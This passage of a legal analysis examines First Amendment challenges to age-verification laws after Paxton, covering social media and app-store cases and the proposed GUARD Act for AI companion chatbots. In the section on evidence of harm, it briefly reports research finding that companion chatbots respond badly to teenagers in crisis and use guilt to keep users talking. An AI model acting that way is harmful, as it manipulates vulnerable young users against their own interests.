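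The charge of circularity is hard to answer, because Thomas's conclusion that adults have no right to avoid the check is what the challengers disputed. His better argument is that shops have long checked IDs for sexual material without challenge. But shops have never needed to check IDs before selling an ordinary novel or newspaper.

As an example of the usual rule, Kagan wrote that if the government demanded identification from anyone who wanted to visit websites about the Supreme Court, the courts would apply strict scrutiny, just as they would to a ban on discussing the subject. Thomas accepts the same principle in his footnote on fully protected speech. All nine justices therefore seem to agree that strict scrutiny applies when a government singles out fully protected speech by its content and requires ID to reach it.

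### How far *Paxton* reaches

Lawyers immediately began arguing about how far the decision extends. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, stresses that the Texas law covers only sites that devote more than a third of their content to material harmful to minors. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a *Cato Supreme Court Review* article by an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the challengers, likewise argues that both the logic and the explicit terms of the decision limit it to such material. The lawyer had lost the case and had a strong motive to read the decision narrowly, but Thomas's footnotes support that reading.

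Mississippi requires social media companies to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor can open an account. Its attorney general, Lynn Fitch, told the Supreme Court that the law would easily pass a lower standard of review than strict scrutiny (Howe, 2025, *Mississippi urges court to uphold restrictions on children's access to social media*). Fitch described the law as a guardrail that protects minors from predators.

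Mississippi's law is hard to defend because minors have a right to see most of what is on social media. To call an age check for social media "incidental," a state must first show that it may restrict minors' access at all, and *Brown*, the video game decision, makes that difficult. Mississippi could instead argue that its law is content-neutral and therefore needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, regardless of how *Paxton* is read.

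### *NetChoice v. Fitch*

At least 16 states have passed laws regulating minors' access to social media, and NetChoice has challenged many of them. Its challenge to Mississippi's law was the first of these to reach the Supreme Court after *Paxton*. Mississippi named the law after Walker Montgomery, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after someone sexually extorted him online. A federal trial judge twice blocked the state from enforcing it against NetChoice's members. The Fifth Circuit set aside the first order and told the judge to analyze the law's coverage more carefully. It then suspended the second order without giving reasons.

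NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the block on the social media age-check law. The Court refused in a single sentence on August 14, 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) noted that no justice dissented. In *Filling in the Blanks in NetChoice v. Fitch*, Calvert (2025) compared the case to a game of ping-pong between the trial and appeals courts and complained that it is sometimes unclear why the state wins.

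Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025) explained his reasoning in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch*. He agreed with the result because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it at that stage. But he thought NetChoice would probably win in the end, and called the law "likely unconstitutional" under the Court's precedents. He cited *Moody* and *Brown* in support and mentioned *Paxton* only for comparison.

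Kavanaugh had joined the *Paxton* majority, so at least one justice who voted to uphold the pornography law does not think that ruling justifies age checks for social media generally. If the three *Paxton* dissenters agreed with him, they would need only one more vote for a majority. However, no other justice joined his opinion, and an emergency order without reasons does not decide whether a law is constitutional.

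Soon after the order, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block all internet addresses in Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Adults there who were willing to show an ID also lost access, as adults did when pornography sites withdrew from states with age-check laws.

### Trial courts and appeals courts

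Kavanaugh said it was "no surprise" that the trial judge had blocked the Mississippi law, because seven other federal trial courts had done the same to similar laws. The seven were in Ohio, Texas, Utah, California, Arkansas, Florida and Georgia. All eight rulings came before the Supreme Court decided *Paxton* on June 27, 2025, so they may be weaker support for the challengers than their number suggests. The judge in Georgia ruled just one day before that decision.

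Challengers have kept winning in trial courts since then. In December 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked Louisiana's requirement that social media companies verify ages and get parents' consent for users under 16. NetChoice reports that it also won a preliminary injunction that month against Arkansas's Act 901, which it said would have dictated how online services display information. It had defeated the state's original age-verification law, Act 689, in March 2025, and has since sued over a revised version of that law.

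Virginia's law requires social media platforms to verify ages and limits users under 16 to one hour a day unless a parent agrees to more, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues Virginia Over Law Limiting Teens' Social Media Use*. It took effect on January 1, 2026. On February 27, a judge issued a preliminary injunction after concluding that NetChoice was likely to succeed in its lawsuit, according to Kalau's *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (2026).

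In June 2026, Judge John Gerrard found that the age-verification and parental-consent rules in Nebraska's social media law would probably violate the rights of both users and companies. But he let the state require a dashboard on which parents can monitor a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The different treatment fits the reasoning in *Ashcroft*, in which the Court preferred tools for parents to checks on everyone.

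Appeals courts have been more receptive to the states. Florida requires certain social media platforms to keep children under 14 from having accounts and to require a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The law does not prescribe how platforms check ages for those accounts. In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, let the state enforce the law during the appeal.

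The Florida panel thought the law was probably content-neutral because it applies to platforms with features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, regardless of what people post on them. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law would probably pass. The trial judge had applied the same test and reached the opposite result because he thought the law burdened far too much speech. Intermediate scrutiny may therefore not be enough to save a law.

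Ohio's law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can open an account, which in practice means finding out which users are under 16. A trial judge had blocked the law under strict scrutiny, but the Sixth Circuit ruled for the state in June 2026. In *netchoice*, Techdirt's running coverage of NetChoice's cases, Masnick and Gellis attack the majority opinion for opening with alarming accounts of social media's effects on children and ignoring contrary evidence. They also blame the technology industry for staying out of *Paxton*, and say the approval of age checks is now spreading beyond pornography.

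The Ninth Circuit has partly overturned NetChoice's victory over California's child-safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax*. That law requires online businesses either to estimate the ages of child users or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The court had earlier declined to rule on the age checks in a separate California law on addictive feeds because they would not begin until 2027, which made a challenge premature.

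Appeals courts have ruled at least partly for the state in disputes over four of the eight laws on Kavanaugh's list, those of Mississippi, Florida, Ohio and California. Counting trial-court injunctions therefore makes the challengers' position look stronger than it is. But some of the states' victories are only temporary, and not all of them rest on the theory that *Paxton* covers ordinary speech. The Supreme Court does not appear to have fully ruled on any of these social media laws.

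### App stores

Texas and Utah have moved the age check from individual websites to the app store. The Texas App Store Accountability Act would require proof of age before anyone could download a mobile app. Users under 18 would need a parent's consent for every download and in-app purchase. *Big Tech sues Texas, says age-verification law is "broad censorship regime"* reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, sued, arguing that the law would restrict access to everything "from ebooks to email to entertainment".

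On December 23, 2025, nine days before the Texas law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman issued a preliminary injunction against it. He compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check every customer's age at the door, and to get a parent's consent before a child could enter and again before the child could buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny and found that Texas had not shown that such a broad rule was necessary.

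A shop that sells pornographic magazines may have to check customers' ages, but this has never meant that every bookshop must. Unlike in *Paxton*, Texas could not defend the check as a way of enforcing the restriction in *Ginsberg*, because most apps contain nothing that is obscene for minors.

Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which had already ruled for Texas in *Paxton* and for Mississippi in *Fitch*. The injunction is therefore more likely to be overturned than it would be in some other circuits.

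Utah was the first state to pass such a law, in March 2025. Deseret News (2026) reports that legislators designed it to avoid the constitutional problems of an earlier age-verification law that a judge had paused in September 2024. App stores would have to verify ages by commercially available methods and get parental consent for minors' accounts, and app developers would have to check users' ages using their own data and information from the store. CCIA sued over this law too, on February 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah's App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

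These cases also matter for the GUARD Act because its committee text lets people prove their age through an app store. If courts strike down the app-store laws, fewer stores will be legally required to verify their customers' ages, though they could still choose to.

The level of scrutiny has often predicted the result, at least until an appeal:

| Law | Speech covered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
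| Communications Decency Act (*Reno*, 1997) | Indecent or patently offensive material online | Strict | Court struck down the bans on this material |
| Child Online Protection Act (*Ashcroft*, 2004) | Commercial web material that is obscene for minors | Strict | Court upheld a preliminary injunction; law never took effect |
| Texas H.B. 1181 (*Paxton*, 2025) | Websites with more than one-third sexual material harmful to minors | Intermediate | Court upheld the age check |
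| Mississippi social media law (*Fitch*) | Social media generally | Strict in the trial court; higher courts gave no test | Supreme Court allowed enforcement during the appeal in August 2025 |
| Florida social media law | Platforms with certain addictive features | Intermediate | Trial judge blocked it; Eleventh Circuit allowed enforcement during the appeal in November 2025 |
| Ohio social media law | Social media accounts for users under 16 | Strict in the trial court | Trial judge blocked it; Sixth Circuit ruled for the state in June 2026 |
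| Texas app-store law | All mobile apps | Strict | Trial judge blocked it in December 2025; Texas appealed |

### Chatbots

No court appears to have ruled on a state law that requires age checks specifically for chatbots. *Garcia* concerned a company's liability for a death, so it did not raise the question.

The Texas app-store ruling comes closest, because the law would have required proof of age before anyone downloaded any chatbot app. But that law also covered every other kind of app. A law limited to companion chatbots would burden much less speech, which would help the government show that it was narrowly tailored, but opponents could more easily call it content-based.

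## How the law might apply to the GUARD Act

Congress has not passed the GUARD Act, so any account of how courts would rule on it is a prediction. If Congress enacted the committee text unchanged, and a judge accepted that conversations with AI companions are protected speech, the judge would have to choose a level of scrutiny. That choice would depend on whether the definition of a companion is content-based and on how broadly *Paxton*, the Texas pornography decision, applies.

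### Whether the definition is content-based

Critics call the bill content-based mainly because it could treat two apps with the same design differently for what they say. For example, two apps might run on the same model and remember the same things about their users. When a user comes back after a weekend, one app writes "I missed you" and the other writes "Your last session was on Friday." The first app is showing "affection or attachment directed toward the user", which can make it a companion under the committee text, while the second probably isn't one.

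Andy Jung made this argument in Techdirt against the bill as introduced, which defined AI companions partly by "friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication". He treats these as subjects of conversation. The committee removed those words, but the phrases it added, such as "emotional disclosures", also describe what people and chatbots say to each other.

Two recent rulings support Jung. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Judge Eric Clay found Ohio's social media law content-based even though he accepted that Ohio may not have meant to single out any topic. The law directed officials to consider a site's subject matter and whether it featured celebrities who appeal to children, and it exempted comment sections on established news sites. The GUARD Act's definition depends on content much more directly than Ohio's law did.

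The other ruling makes it harder to defend the bill as a rule about product design. An Arkansas law would have barred social media companies from designing their platforms or algorithms in ways that could "cause" addiction or suicide among users. Judge Timothy Brooks held that these provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*.

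The government's best reply is that the bill regulates how a chatbot behaves, whatever the topic or opinion. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a billboard rule that treated signs differently if they advertised something located elsewhere. It held that the rule was content-neutral even though an inspector had to read each sign to apply it. Government lawyers could add that the Eleventh Circuit regarded Florida's social media law as probably content-neutral because its coverage depends on features such as endless scrolling. They could argue that a chatbot's persistent persona is also a feature.

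However, Austin's inspectors read the signs only to see whether they advertised something on the same site. In the GUARD Act, Congress objects to the affectionate words themselves because of how they affect the child who reads them. The Supreme Court held in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) that "Listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation." The bill's findings that companions spread "harmful or sexually explicit content" and "manipulate emotions" also weaken the government's position. Most courts would probably find the definition content-based.

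### Whether *Paxton* allows a milder test

A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, but in *Paxton* the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that was content-based in the ordinary sense. Barthold argues that this exception covers only material that is obscene for minors. He says extending it to chatbots would create a new category of speech that is unprotected for minors, which the Court refused to do for violent video games in *Brown*. R Street likewise says that precedent allows blanket age checks only in narrow circumstances, such as for adult websites.

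Supporters could read *Paxton* more broadly, as allowing a government to demand proof of age to enforce any valid age limit. On that reading, if Congress may bar minors from companions, the check on adults is a side effect of enforcing the ban. This is a fair reading of much of Justice Thomas's opinion, but it assumes that the ban is valid. Under *Brown*, most of what minors would discuss with a companion is protected speech, so the government would first have to defend the ban under strict scrutiny.

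Joel Thayer argues that AI companies have a weaker speech interest than social media companies, Medill News Service reported. A court that agreed might review the law less strictly when AI companies challenge it. An adult who wants to use an AI companion without showing an ID would still have as strong a claim, because the adult's own writing and reading are at stake.

The government's most useful precedent may be the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the Texas app-store law. Judge Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit suspended his order, and by late May Texas could enforce the law (Texas Public Radio, *Texas' app age verification law allowed to go into effect for now*, 2026). The court gave its reasons on June 4 in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026).

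The Fifth Circuit reasoned that an app's store listing is commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, because it proposes a transaction. This is true even of free apps, the court said, because users provide their personal data in exchange. It therefore held that the law should face intermediate scrutiny at most. The court concluded that age checks and parental consent probably passed that test because they were a "reasonable fit" with the goal of protecting children's data, safety and privacy. It added in a footnote that the law might not regulate speech at all.

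This would help the GUARD Act's defenders, because the Texas law covers nearly every app and isn't limited to sexual material. They could argue that opening a companion account is also a transaction in which a child accepts terms of service and gives up data. But a store listing is meant to get someone to download an app, while a companion's reply about a grandparent's death doesn't propose a sale. Unlike the GUARD Act, the Texas law also applies to apps regardless of their content.

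The order carries less weight than a final decision because it is only a prediction of who will win the appeal, and one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed to suspend the injunction without joining the reasoning. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, Goldman criticizes the court for initially suspending the injunction without an opinion, which he says makes such a decision virtually impossible to appeal.

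Where opponents sued could therefore matter a great deal. Because the GUARD Act would be a federal law, they could choose among courts in several parts of the country and would probably avoid Texas. The Supreme Court might also clarify the law first. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026), NetChoice was preparing in October to ask the justices to review the Ohio decision. If the Court doesn't clarify the law, most courts outside the Fifth Circuit would probably apply strict scrutiny to the companion ban and its age check.

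### Whether the evidence shows a compelling interest

The bill declares that protecting children from companions "that simulate human interaction without accountability is a compelling governmental interest". Courts would not treat that declaration as proof. They already accept that protecting children's physical and psychological welfare is a compelling interest, but in *Brown* the Supreme Court also asked for evidence that violent games directly caused harm. The GUARD Act's findings cite no studies, and without a committee report the government would have to gather most of its evidence during the lawsuit.

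The government would have some evidence to support the Act. Researchers have found companion chatbots responding badly to teenagers in crisis and using guilt to keep users talking. The evidence that these chatbots make minors lonelier or more likely to harm themselves is much thinner, and a judge who required the kind of proof that California lacked in *Brown* would probably find it insufficient.

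But Judge Clay required less proof in the Ohio case. He acknowledged that much of the evidence on social media showed only correlation, yet found it strong enough to satisfy strict scrutiny. He relied on the Surgeon General's advisory and on research linking social media to depression and body dysmorphia, and noted that NetChoice had not shown that other media did the same damage. Government lawyers could build a similar case from tests of companion apps and the deaths that families blame on chatbots.

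But no other judge shared Clay's reasoning on this point. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding whether the law survived strict scrutiny, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented because he thought it did not. Calvert (2026) also criticizes the ruling in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*.

Even if other judges followed Clay, his opinion would support the GUARD Act less than it supports Ohio's law. He distinguished *Brown* partly because Ohio did not restrict which ideas children could see, and he called parental consent a "marginal burden". The GUARD Act bars minors from companions even if their parents consent, and its definition of a companion depends on the content of a chatbot's responses.

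Better evidence of harm might not save the bill either. In December 2025, a federal judge permanently blocked Louisiana's age checks for social media. The judge ruled that even if social media did harm minors, the state had not tailored its law narrowly enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025). In the app-store ruling published by FindLaw, Pitman cited a brief describing "suicides following chatbot interactions" and called the consequences of harmful apps substantial, but still found the Texas law too broad.

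### Whether Congress could burden speech less

Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that milder measures would not protect minors as well. Opponents could propose at least five:

| Alternative | What adults would have to do | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, including a child flag on a device | Nothing | Children whose parents don't use them |
| Rules on how companions behave | Nothing, if the rules apply to all users | Attachment that forms without any forbidden tactic |
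| Penalties for harmful conduct | Nothing | Harm that occurs before a prosecution |
| Age estimation, with an ID as a fallback | Usually a face scan, or nothing if the company uses account data | Minors who seem older than they are |
| Age checks only for sexual material | Prove their age when they ask for it | Manipulation that isn't sexual |

Parental controls have the strongest support in precedent, since the Supreme Court preferred filters to age checks in *Ashcroft*. ITIF reports that Meta already bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves. In the Ohio case, Clay was not persuaded by such tools, because parents can't adjust the settings on a platform they don't know their child has joined. That criticism applies less to a flag on a child's phone, which would block every age-restricted app that checked for it. But many parents might never turn the flag on, and the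 government could fairly argue that the children of those parents need protection most.

One advantage of rules on behavior is that several states are already trying them. ITIF lists nine states that require chatbots to respond to suicidal users with measures such as a crisis referral. California also makes companies report each year how often they issue these referrals. Judges could eventually learn from these reports how widely companies use this alternative, but not whether it prevents suicides.

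These rules might also face First Amendment challenges, as the Arkansas ruling shows. Barthold thinks a crisis referral requirement could conceivably pass strict scrutiny, but he objects to laws that make a chatbot end the conversation. A narrow duty to give a child in danger a phone number would still burden adults much less than making them all prove their age.

Another alternative is already in the GUARD Act, whose criminal offenses would punish companies for chatbots that engage minors in sexual conduct or solicit their suicide. Opponents could ask why Congress also needs to exclude every minor from companions that do neither. The government would answer that a prosecution comes too late to protect the child, and that the offenses don't address emotional dependence. That answer is reasonable, but dependence is the harm with the weakest evidence.

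Age estimation is less useful to opponents because the committee text may already allow it. Government lawyers would have good reason to argue that it does, since this would make the bill look less burdensome. They could also cite a March 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit could not say, on the evidence it had, that California's age-estimation requirement was invalid on its face (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). However, California's law gives companies a way to avoid estimating ages, while the GUARD Act gives AI companion companies no way to avoid the check.

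Congress could make a more modest change by requiring every companion company to accept at least one method that doesn't tell it who the user is, such as a confirmation from a phone maker. The government might find this alternative the hardest to oppose. The bill already counts that method as adequate, so the change would exclude as many minors as the current bill does. But the current bill lets a company insist on a driver's license, and under strict scrutiny the government would struggle to explain why adults should bear that extra burden.

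If strict scrutiny applied, the age check and the ban on minors would probably both fail, mainly because these alternatives exist. The result would be less certain if new research clearly tied companion chatbots to self-harm and states found that their milder laws weren't working.

### Whether age checks keep minors out

Under strict scrutiny, the government would need to show that ID checks protect minors better than the alternatives. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy, but the law must still advance its purpose. The available evidence shows that checks change where people go online, but there is much less evidence about minors in particular.

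State pornography laws provide the closest American comparison. Studies by Lang, Listyg and colleagues and by Brown, Davis and Pope both found a shift toward sites that ignored those laws, but neither study's results are specific to minors.

Britain began requiring strict age checks for online pornography in July 2025. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub fell by 47 percent in about two weeks. But use of virtual private networks rose sharply over the same period. The drop also includes adults who refused to prove their age, so it doesn't measure the share of minors the checks stopped.

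Late in 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on ten social media platforms, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to Techdirt's *age verification* coverage. Barthold cites a March 2026 Reuters report that one-fifth of Australian teenagers still used TikTok and Snapchat. That is a large gap in enforcement, but if most teenagers had used those apps before the ban, it would still have kept many of them off.

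CEI argues that age checks drive users to sites that ignore the law and carry worse content. The pornography studies support the first half of that claim. Something similar could happen with AI companions, since a determined teenager could borrow an adult's account, find a foreign service or run a model on a home computer. A foreign companion might have no crisis referrals, which would leave that teenager less safe than before.

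The government could reply that no age limit works perfectly and that even a weak barrier may stop a curious 11-year-old. That argument would probably be enough under intermediate scrutiny. It would be harder to win under strict scrutiny, because the government would have to compare an imperfect age check with parental controls and rules on chatbots' behavior, and nobody seems to have tested these against each other for AI companions.

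### If intermediate scrutiny applied

The government would have a much better chance under the milder test, because opponents could not win just by naming a less restrictive alternative. But the government would still have to show that the ID check serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

The differences between the GUARD Act and the Texas law in *Paxton* help both sides. The GUARD Act lists more ways to prove adulthood than the Texas law did, and some reveal less about the user. But the Texas law forbade websites and their contractors to keep identifying information, while the GUARD Act lets companies keep age-check data for as long as compliance reasonably requires. The GUARD Act also requires an account and repeat age checks. The biggest difference is that the Texas law covered only sites with a substantial share of sexual material, while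 the GUARD Act covers an AI companion even if it never discusses sex.

Judge Halil Ozerden found that Mississippi's social media law probably burdened "substantially more speech than is necessary" because it restricted minors' access to content whether or not the content harmed them, according to MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*. The same criticism applies to a ban that keeps a teenager from discussing algebra with an AI companion. But higher courts let Mississippi enforce its law during the appeal, so opponents of the GUARD Act couldn't count on Ozerden's reasoning.

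Government lawyers would say that attachment to a chatbot can grow out of any topic, so a ban limited to harmful topics would not work. If a court accepted that, it would probably uphold the ID check for apps built to simulate relationships. It would have more trouble justifying the check for a general assistant, because most of the speech behind it would have nothing to do with a relationship.

### A sexual role-play app and a general assistant

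A court would probably uphold the ID check for an app that offers little besides sexual role-play, much of it obscene for minors. The government could rely on *Paxton* almost directly, since minors have no right to that material and the check would mainly affect adults who came for it. Even Barthold thinks a Michigan bill's rule against erotic chats with minors seems constitutional after that decision. Opponents could object that the GUARD Act applies regardless of how much of an app's content is sexual, but this would matter little in a case about such an app.

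If a court decides that a general assistant is a companion because it remembers users' troubles and responds with affection, the company would have to freeze all its users' accounts, including those of people who use it only for tax questions or recipes. Teenagers would no longer be able to use it for research or to talk about their troubles. Hardly any of this speech is obscene for minors, so *Paxton* would offer the law little support, and Pitman's comparison with checking ages at a bookstore's door would fit well. The age check would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny and could well fail intermediate scrutiny.

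A judge might avoid that conclusion by deciding that the assistant isn't a companion. When a law's wording is unclear, courts prefer a reading that keeps the law constitutional, and "sustained" is vague enough to permit one. The law would then stand, but the assistant's maker wouldn't have to check ages. The company might also separate the affectionate version from the ordinary one, so that only people who wanted the affectionate version had to prove their age.

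### Vagueness

Companies could also argue that the definition is too vague. Under constitutional due process, laws must give fair notice of what they require and limit arbitrary enforcement. CEI called the definition in the introduced bill a "regulatory minefield" with no objective technical benchmarks. The committee replaced that definition, but a company still can't measure "emotional disclosures" or know how long an interaction must last to be "sustained".

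The Ohio case suggests that this argument would not invalidate the whole law. Clay accepted that Ohio's rules might be vague for some websites, but the Sixth Circuit strikes down a law as vague on its face only if it is vague in all its applications. The GUARD Act would clearly cover an app that sells simulated girlfriends. Other courts may be less demanding, because the Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some conduct.

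Courts apply a stricter vagueness test to laws that affect speech, but relax it somewhat for laws that carry only civil penalties and require some awareness of wrongdoing. The GUARD Act's age-check rules carry civil penalties but don't require awareness of wrongdoing. A company could owe up to $250,000 per violation even if it honestly believed that its assistant wasn't a companion. Unlike the GUARD Act, the Texas app-store law protects developers who apply standard age ratings in good faith, and the Fifth Circuit relied partly on that protection when it rejected a vagueness claim.

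The Attorney General could reduce the problem by issuing regulations with examples. Without them, the maker of a general assistant would have a credible argument that the definition is vague as applied to its product. A judge would probably read the definition narrowly rather than strike it down.

### Who could sue, and what they could win

A facial challenge to the whole GUARD Act would be difficult because the bill covers such different products. *Moody* requires challengers to show how a law would apply across everything it covers. Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not done this for the state's law, and the Fifth Circuit thought the challengers to the app-store law were "highly unlikely" to meet the standard.

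The process can also be slow. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked Florida's content moderation law in 2021, in one of the two original *Moody* cases. The Supreme Court later sent the case back, and in June 2026 he declined to rule for either side without a trial, according to Techdirt's coverage of the facial challenge.

An as-applied challenge, which asks a court to stop enforcement only against particular parties or products, would be easier to win. The maker of a general assistant would be a better plaintiff than the maker of a sexual role-play app, because the bill is hardest to defend when applied to general assistants.

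Trade groups may have trouble suing on behalf of young users. Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert minors' rights, and Clay reasoned that NetChoice's members profit from holding minors' attention even when this harms the minors. That view conflicts with Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, which let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive information. An adult user could avoid the problem by suing on their own behalf. Courts sometimes let plaintiffs use a pseudonym, which would help someone suing to stay anonymous.

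A successful challenge to the GUARD Act might protect few people. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts generally may not block a law for everyone when an order limited to the plaintiffs would fully protect them. The Fifth Circuit applied that rule to the app-store law, saying any injunction should cover only the plaintiffs and the trade group's identified members. If one adult won such an order against the GUARD Act, AI companion companies would need some way to recognize that person to waive the check. A class action could cover many more users.

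The bill's severability clause would also limit the effect of a ruling against the law. Any part a court didn't find unconstitutional would stay in force, including the law's application to other people and circumstances. A court could therefore block the ID check for a general assistant and leave it in force for companion apps. It could also strike down the notices alone. A federal judge blocked Colorado's required health notices for young social media users on First Amendment grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports.

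The age check and the ban on minors would be harder to separate. If a court struck down only the check, companies would still have to turn away minors, but the ban applies when the bill's verification process finds that a user is underage, and that process would be gone. If it struck down only the ban, adults would have to prove their age for no purpose. A court would probably strike down both and leave the criminal offenses in place.
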